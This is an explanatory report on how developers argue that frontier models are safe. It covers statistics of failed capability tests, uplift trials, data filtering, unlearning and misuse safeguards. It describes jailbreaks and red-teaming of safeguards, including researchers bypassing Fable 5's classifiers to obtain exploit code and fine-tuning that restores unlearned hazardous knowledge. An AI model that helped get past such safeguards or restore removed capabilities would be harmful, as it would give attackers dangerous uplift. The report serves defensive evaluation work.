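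An upper limit of 1% on the success rate is not reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 1%. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 500 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the developer would need about 29,000 straight failures, or about 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

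Whether an attacker can make 500 attempts depends on the resources each one requires and on how easily the attacker can recognise success. Someone attacking a widely used program can practise on a private copy, where a computer can check at once whether the attack worked. A failed attempt in a biology laboratory may take weeks. The same null result is therefore much weaker evidence of safety in cybersecurity than in biology.

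The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one task often aren't. If the 300 attempts were ten at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always solved a task or never did, the developer would effectively have only 30 results, and the upper limit would be almost 10%. Adding attempts at suitable new tasks can fix this. About 850 independent attempts without a success would raise confidence in the 1% limit from 95% to 99.98%, but that confidence accounts only for bad luck in the sample. If the tasks were poor proxies or the elicitation was weak, repeating the test would only make the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

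### Benchmarks and human trials

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, is often cheap enough to run hundreds of times. But it measures the model itself, and many threat models involve a person using it. A human trial directly measures uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks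 that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four participants with the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. So few people finished that the comparison is too imprecise to be good evidence of inability. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the models group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

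The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model to the pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that access helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It does fit the more detailed records, which show that for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the group with AI access completed the step.

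An inability argument needs evidence that the uplift is below a stated margin, so a finding of "no significant difference" is not enough. The important number is therefore the upper end of the interval. If the developer had set its limit at a threefold increase on a typical task, the pooled estimate would support its claim, but the trial would be inconclusive if the limit were a doubling.

The trial also shows that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice. Frontier models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave the novices wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Benchmarks may therefore overestimate the danger from novices, but the trial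 may underestimate it, because 40% of the participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more practised users might have benefited more.

The result is weak evidence about current models. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, the test report published with a model, described Mythos 5 without safeguards as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgement is about a different kind of user, but it shows how much the models had changed. Trials are also too slow to keep up with new releases. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks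 apart.

### Which thresholds models have crossed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two upper levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". If a model is High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If it is Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August it wrote that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached that level.

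Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two more that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. Showing that a model has a capability is much easier than showing that it lacks one, because a few successes against real software are enough, whereas no number of failures would prove that the capability is absent.

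The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the same trend with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would appear almost one time in five even if the two versions were equally good, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. Either result rules out a claim that the model cannot complete the attack.

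This test could overstate or understate what a model can do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so success there does not show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. But models got further when they could process more text. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and an attacker with more money could pay for more.

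In biology and chemistry, Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities (making known weapons) from CB-2 capabilities (making new ones). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, mainly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. This reasoning is sound if the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was sound. In June, however, Anthropic had called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A series of modest improvements can also cross a threshold without any single one looking decisive.

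Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an account of the trial behind it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the model to write reports on two research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have put it over that threshold. This is a serious gap in an inability argument, because without a pass mark the developer can explain away any score. Goemans and colleagues require a pass mark for each test.

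Anthropic's CB-2 threshold may also have moved. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, reports that the threshold once referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. It is also harder to test, because few people have the expertise to serve as a comparison. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision on that model depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations.

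When a model is close to a threshold, an estimate may not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Anthropic would cross it if AI doubled the pace of the company's progress, and the Mythos 5.2 card puts the model below that level. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 1.88 times, but the 95% interval runs from 1.62 to 2.28 and so includes a doubling. A day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, which the threshold also covers, and not on what it had observed in current ones.

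For the most capable models, developers can now argue inability only for very demanding tasks, such as designing new weapons or fully automating AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain. Barnett and Thiergart would not let a developer proceed on that basis alone. They think a developer must act no later than when a test detects a dangerous capability, and should set its red lines much lower than it would if tests were reliable. To argue inability for a stronger model, a developer would have to make the model less capable in the dangerous field, by keeping the knowledge out of its training or removing it afterwards.

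## Can a dangerous capability be kept out of a model or removed from it?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A developer can keep the model from learning about a subject by leaving out text about it. The developer can also try to erase the knowledge afterwards, or train the network so that the knowledge collects in a part that can be removed. Any of these would strengthen an inability argument by giving the developer a reason to expect the model to fail its capability tests.

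### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons) and some without it. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training phase. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

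O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could guess. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

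They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge.

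Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be harder to obtain than the computing. The stand-in datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous collection would probably require rarer expertise.

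Filtering also failed to stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

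Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, with no significant loss elsewhere. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its 8.7-point lead over guessing. But even the unfiltered model scored low, and the researchers left for later work whether the reduction would survive fine-tuning. They also found that adding a second classifier, which had scored best on artificial test documents, slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by the classifier's accuracy alone, and may have to train a model to find out whether the filter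 works.

Filtering training data is difficult partly because a harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its performance fell slightly in biology, a neighbouring subject they wanted to preserve.

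A topic filter can also miss text that teaches the skill without mentioning the topic. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token contributes to a capability. In a test on a small fine-tuning set, removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence on biosecurity knowledge raised the model's prediction error 21 times as much as removing a random 10%. Doing the same for a whole pretraining collection would take far more compute.

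Companies have said little about their own filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. The article also quotes Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, calling the large companies "incredibly secretive". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for a different purpose, to remove personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for the future. A reviewer of a safety case would need to know what a filter removed and what it missed.

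### Erasing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning changes the parameters of a model that has already learned the subject. It costs far less than pretraining again, and a developer can use it when a danger is discovered late. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for unlearning and an early method called RMU. The benchmark has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). RMU trains the model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text while processing other text much as before.

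Later tests showed that the knowledge was usually still there. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. The experimenters concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than training a model to refuse.

A different test gives more direct evidence that the knowledge remains. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask about the others. If it answers correctly, the retraining can't have supplied the answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that leading methods had shown recovery rates above 88% after this kind of retraining. Most unlearning is therefore a safeguard under the earlier criterion for dividing the two branches, and belongs to the harmlessness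 branch.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering the training data leaves a model with the same gaps for every user, but the same virology can help both a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist. Companies would like to sell that knowledge to the laboratory without giving it to the terrorist, but training a separate frontier model for each kind of customer is too expensive. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes controlling which parameters each piece of training data can change. Knowledge of a chosen subject then collects in one region of the network, which the developer can delete.

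Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Training needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Teaching the subject back took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU.

The advantage of selective training is that it tolerates bad labels. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a collection with a million hazardous documents, such a filter would miss 20,000 and discard more than a million harmless ones. A filtered model learns from the hazardous documents that the classifier misses. With selective training, the part of the network that already specialises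 in the subject tends to absorb the material from unlabelled documents, and the developer then deletes that part.

In a larger test, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the subject nearly as well as never training on it, and a single training run could yield 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules. When the researchers took the labels off half the data, their method removed knowledge better than filtering did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. Nobody has tried the method at frontier scale, and Anthropic has not used it in any Claude product. Still, AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic, reports in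 its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named it as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

These methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead start from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or "experts". They add new experts, train the hazardous knowledge into them and then remove them. The original model scored 83.2% on the benchmark's biology questions. The best earlier unlearning method lowered the score to 44.1%, but 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3%. The new method lowered it to 32.4%, and the same fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%.

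The comparison may overstate how well the method works. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this fine-tuning and removes them again afterward, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge during the training. Someone who downloads the public version and retrains it has no reason to do this. The result is therefore better evidence that the method withstands the developer's own later training than that it withstands an attacker's.

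A safety case that relies on the module's absence covers only the public version. If the company keeps a full version for trusted customers, it needs a separate argument that the full version is harmless.

### Narrow models and small models

A developer could also train a model on only one kind of data. A protein model trained only on amino acid sequences, for example, can't write malware or talk a novice through a laboratory procedure, because it has never learned language or code. But a model this narrow is useless outside its field, so it can't replace a general assistant.

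A narrow model may still be dangerous within its field. Maiwald and colleagues warn that people could misuse biological models to help design new pathogens. The developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training. To test how well this filtering works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on average, and hardly affected predictions for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and some families showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance for about $80 or less.

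Collecting the data is easier for protein models than O'Brien and colleagues hope it will be for language models, because protein sequences are in public databases. Many biological tools are also open to modification. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Limiting scale means training a model with fewer parameters or less computing. This makes the model worse at everything, including the work that customers pay for, but developers don't need a list of forbidden subjects. The low score of Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model suggests that a small enough language model has little knowledge of weapons. But no size is safe for every purpose, since a model with 3 billion parameters, tiny compared with a frontier model, can still be very good at working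 with proteins.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, and Roland and colleagues found the same for removable modules up to 5 billion parameters. Both compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In absolute terms, Roland and colleagues found that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Because a capability threshold is an absolute level, a filtered model could cross it as it grows, even while falling further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

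### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Specialised biological knowledge is relatively easy to find and leave out of training data. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 test prompts, is based on the observation that only a tiny fraction of the biomedical literature concerns methods that could contribute to a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but fails for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

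Offensive cyber skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what it does and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. Fixing ordinary bugs takes the same skill. A developer could filter out attack manuals and known exploits, but removing the rest would spoil the model's ability to program. During OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found two unreported flaws that no document described, so there was nothing about them to filter out.

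Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module and measured the effect by how well the model predicted text. Jin and colleagues lowered scores on the benchmark's cybersecurity questions, which are multiple-choice. Neither result shows that the model would fail to break into a computer. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

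### Search and reasoning

A model that lacks a fact may be able to look it up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that search tools limit what any change to training can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person could find anything the search tool can. This is a good answer when the hard part is finding the information, but a weaker one when it is understanding fifty papers and applying them to a particular problem, because a filtered model may still do that better than a novice. To settle this, a developer would have to test the filtered model with search switched on against people who have only the search engine.

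A capable model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from what it still knows. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could stop becoming more effective as models grow, and even become less effective, if large models can learn from the few dangerous examples that slip through or from a handful supplied in a prompt. The filtering experiments don't settle this, because their language models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and were too weak to reason well at length. A model couldn't deduce some facts, because they can only be learned by experiment. Rathi and Radford also point out that a model forced to work out what it doesn't know would have to write down more of its reasoning, giving monitoring software more chances to catch it. That supports the harmlessness branch, but it isn't evidence of inability. O'Brien himself has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but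 "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

### What a safety case could claim

None of these methods replaces the capability tests, but each can support a claim that the tests alone could not.

| Method | Claim it could support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The model never learned most of a specified body of knowledge | Missed documents, search, reasoning, retraining |
| Unlearning | The model does not show the knowledge in ordinary use | The knowledge is probably still there |
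| Removable parts | The public version is about as ignorant as a filtered model | Frontier scale, and the full version inside the company |
| Narrow training | The model cannot do tasks that need other kinds of data | Dangers within its own field |
| Limited scale | The model is too weak for a given threat model | Better tools and later training |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can support the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability with safeguards, such as controls on search and fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can't, so its claim has to hold for any modified version that someone could make. Unlearning adds almost no support for such a claim. Filtering the training data adds more, because an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

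Once a model's parameters are released, one skilled person could retrain it and publish the result, and nobody after that would need the training data or the skill. Release could therefore be dangerous even if anyone able to assemble the right data is already expert enough not to need the model. Before releasing the parameters, a developer should retrain the model with as much data and money as the best-placed attacker is likely to have, and test whether the retrained version is still below the threshold.

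## How can a developer show that people will not misuse a dangerous model?

If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, its developer has to show that people who would misuse it will not get enough help to succeed. Safeguards make misuse slower, more expensive and riskier for the person attempting it, but they seldom make it impossible. The developer's argument therefore has to cover how much effort misuse would take and how many people would make that effort.

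### What the safeguards do

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, groups safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective after release.

The most basic system safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Users can sometimes get round this with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that the training is shallow and mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Developers can also train the model on known jailbreaks, but Shah and colleagues doubt that this will ever stop all of them. Researchers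 have written more than 9,000 papers on a similar weakness in image-recognition systems and after a decade have largely failed to solve it.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A jailbreak then has to fool the classifiers as well as the model. Checking all traffic takes computing power and slows the service, so Shah and colleagues suggest using a check that needs little computing power for every request and a larger model for the doubtful ones. Classifiers also block some harmless requests by mistake. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Even if it caught every harmful request, it would block about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one.

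Banning a user achieves little if the user can open a new account in a minute, so a developer that relies on bans also needs identity checks like those banks use. It can also reserve the most dangerous abilities for organisations it has vetted. To keep its safeguards effective, it can pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, then retrain the model and classifiers on each one.

These measures are useless against someone who has a copy of the parameters. To prevent theft, Shah and colleagues recommend giving employees access only when they need it, putting a narrow, well-defended interface between the parameters and other software, and eventually keeping the parameters encrypted even while the model runs.

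### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of harm. The developer has to show that its model adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The example uses an imaginary developer and illustrative numbers. The attackers are novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

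Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, and graders compare each answer with what an unprotected version would give. The results are plotted as a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because banning testers would interrupt the main test. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to estimate how long a banned user would take to regain access, and the developer adds that time for each ban a tester would have received.

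The curves are useful only if the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success and make sure they own no shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the model passes. The testers may also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order.

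The next step is a model of the attackers. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after t days with the unprotected model. Q is the number of useful requests per day, and E(r) is the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of success with the protected model, p_post, then follows from

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. To get the expected harm per year, R, the developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. It then multiplies by the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage per success, D:

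R = a × D × average chance of success

The harm that the model adds is R with the protected model minus R with no model at all.

For example, suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack, that a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and that an attacker can use two answers from the model a day. The red team needs one day to get each request past the safeguards. An attack that would take 30 days with the unprotected model involves 60 requests, so the safeguards add 60 days, for a total of 90. The chances of success below are invented.

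| Days an attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 90 | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 270 | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 15 | 228 | 30 |

The model adds 213 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 15 with them. If the limit is 20, the developer can release it with safeguards. But 15 expected deaths a year means one additional successful attack about every 67 years, which is 150,000 times as frequent as the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. That limit was a one in ten million chance per year of an event this deadly. Safeguards that only slow attackers down can't meet it unless almost nobody attempts an attack.

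The result also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 270 days, and fewer would give up after 30 days, the added harm rises from 15 to 25 and the same safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

They also say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious inputs. It assumes, for example, that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. A sensible attacker would look up the easy answers elsewhere and use the model only for the hard ones, which would reduce the time lost to safeguards. When safeguards are very strong, the formula can also give attackers a lower chance of success with the protected model than with no model. Attackers could stop using the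 model, so a developer should never let p_post fall below the chance of success without it.

### Responding when the estimate rises

After release, far more people will look for jailbreaks than are on any red team, so a risk estimate made before release soon goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues set three rules for their developer. It must not release the model if the estimated risk is above the limit. It must keep the red team working after release, with access to any jailbreaks in circulation. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, it must repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month, before the risk exceeds the limit.

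To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and total failure of the safeguards. Attackers who were partway through an attempt kept their progress and continued at the speed the unprotected model allowed. The risk took three months to pass the limit because these attacks need months of work. A month would be too long if a user could do large-scale harm within days, and the researchers leave such threats as an open problem. The method may therefore suit biological weapons better than cyberattacks, for which a few answers could be enough.

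### Testing the argument itself

Google DeepMind's plan, which Shah and colleagues published a month earlier, has the red team test the safety case itself. The team picks out assumptions the argument depends on, such as the claim that classifiers detect questions about a certain stage of weapon-making, and looks for cases where they fail. If it finds one, the developer has to decide whether the argument still holds or needs more work. Real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team, so the team gets advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the model with weaker safeguards. The developer should also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

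Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach a capability, and that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues' attacker model is one attempt to relate the two.

The AI Security Institute's principles let the developer choose the method. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence. It also suggests that the developer's initial statement of what the safeguards must achieve specify the attackers, as a threat model does.

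A red team that finds nothing provides only limited evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such a result does not show the risk is low, and that results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. The arithmetic is the same as for failed capability tests. If 100 testers each spend a month looking for a serious jailbreak and all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of similar people would find one in a month. If 10,000 such people tried, up to 300 might succeed, and any one of them could publish the method.

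### How well safeguards have held

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues cited tests by the American and British government institutes as showing that existing models were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Companies have since reported improvements. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests on OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

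That reduces the failure rate almost fivefold, but 8.5% is still high for someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. In practice, an answer that gets past the model's refusals still has to get past the other checks, and bans limit how often an attacker can try. A developer also can't determine from the refusal rate how long a determined person would need to get useful help, which the attacker model requires.

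OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The extra checks might also pause or stop some long-running tasks.

### Restricted release: Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave access to a consortium of technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon's cloud service offered the model only to organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later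 extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, access to the next two Mythos models is limited to vetted partners.

OpenAI judged Astra's cyber abilities Critical and restricted part of what the model can do. It planned to release the model broadly, but said it would open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, which gives it a reason to widen access.

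In the attacker model, restricting access mainly reduces the number of attempts. The developer then has to show that the people with access are trustworthy and that nobody else can get in, instead of showing that the safeguards would resist any member of the public. For Mythos Preview, the claim that nobody else could get in failed on the day of the announcement. Members of a private online group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* quotes Anthropic as saying that it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

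This group did not want to cause harm, so the lack of harm is not evidence that the restriction worked. A safety case based on vetting also has to cover the partners' contractors and how well they protect their accounts, which the developer doesn't fully control. Restriction also deprives defenders without access of help in finding vulnerabilities. TechRadar reports that Mythos found 271 in a version of the Firefox browser.

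### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

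Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

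Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those requests and not the dangerous abilities. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak added almost no expected harm, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. This is a good argument, but the test results come from a company that had an interest in getting its models back online. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that US government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

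Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The repair took less than the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, and shutting the model down took hours. But a 99% success rate against one known technique is little evidence that the classifier will block the next one, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

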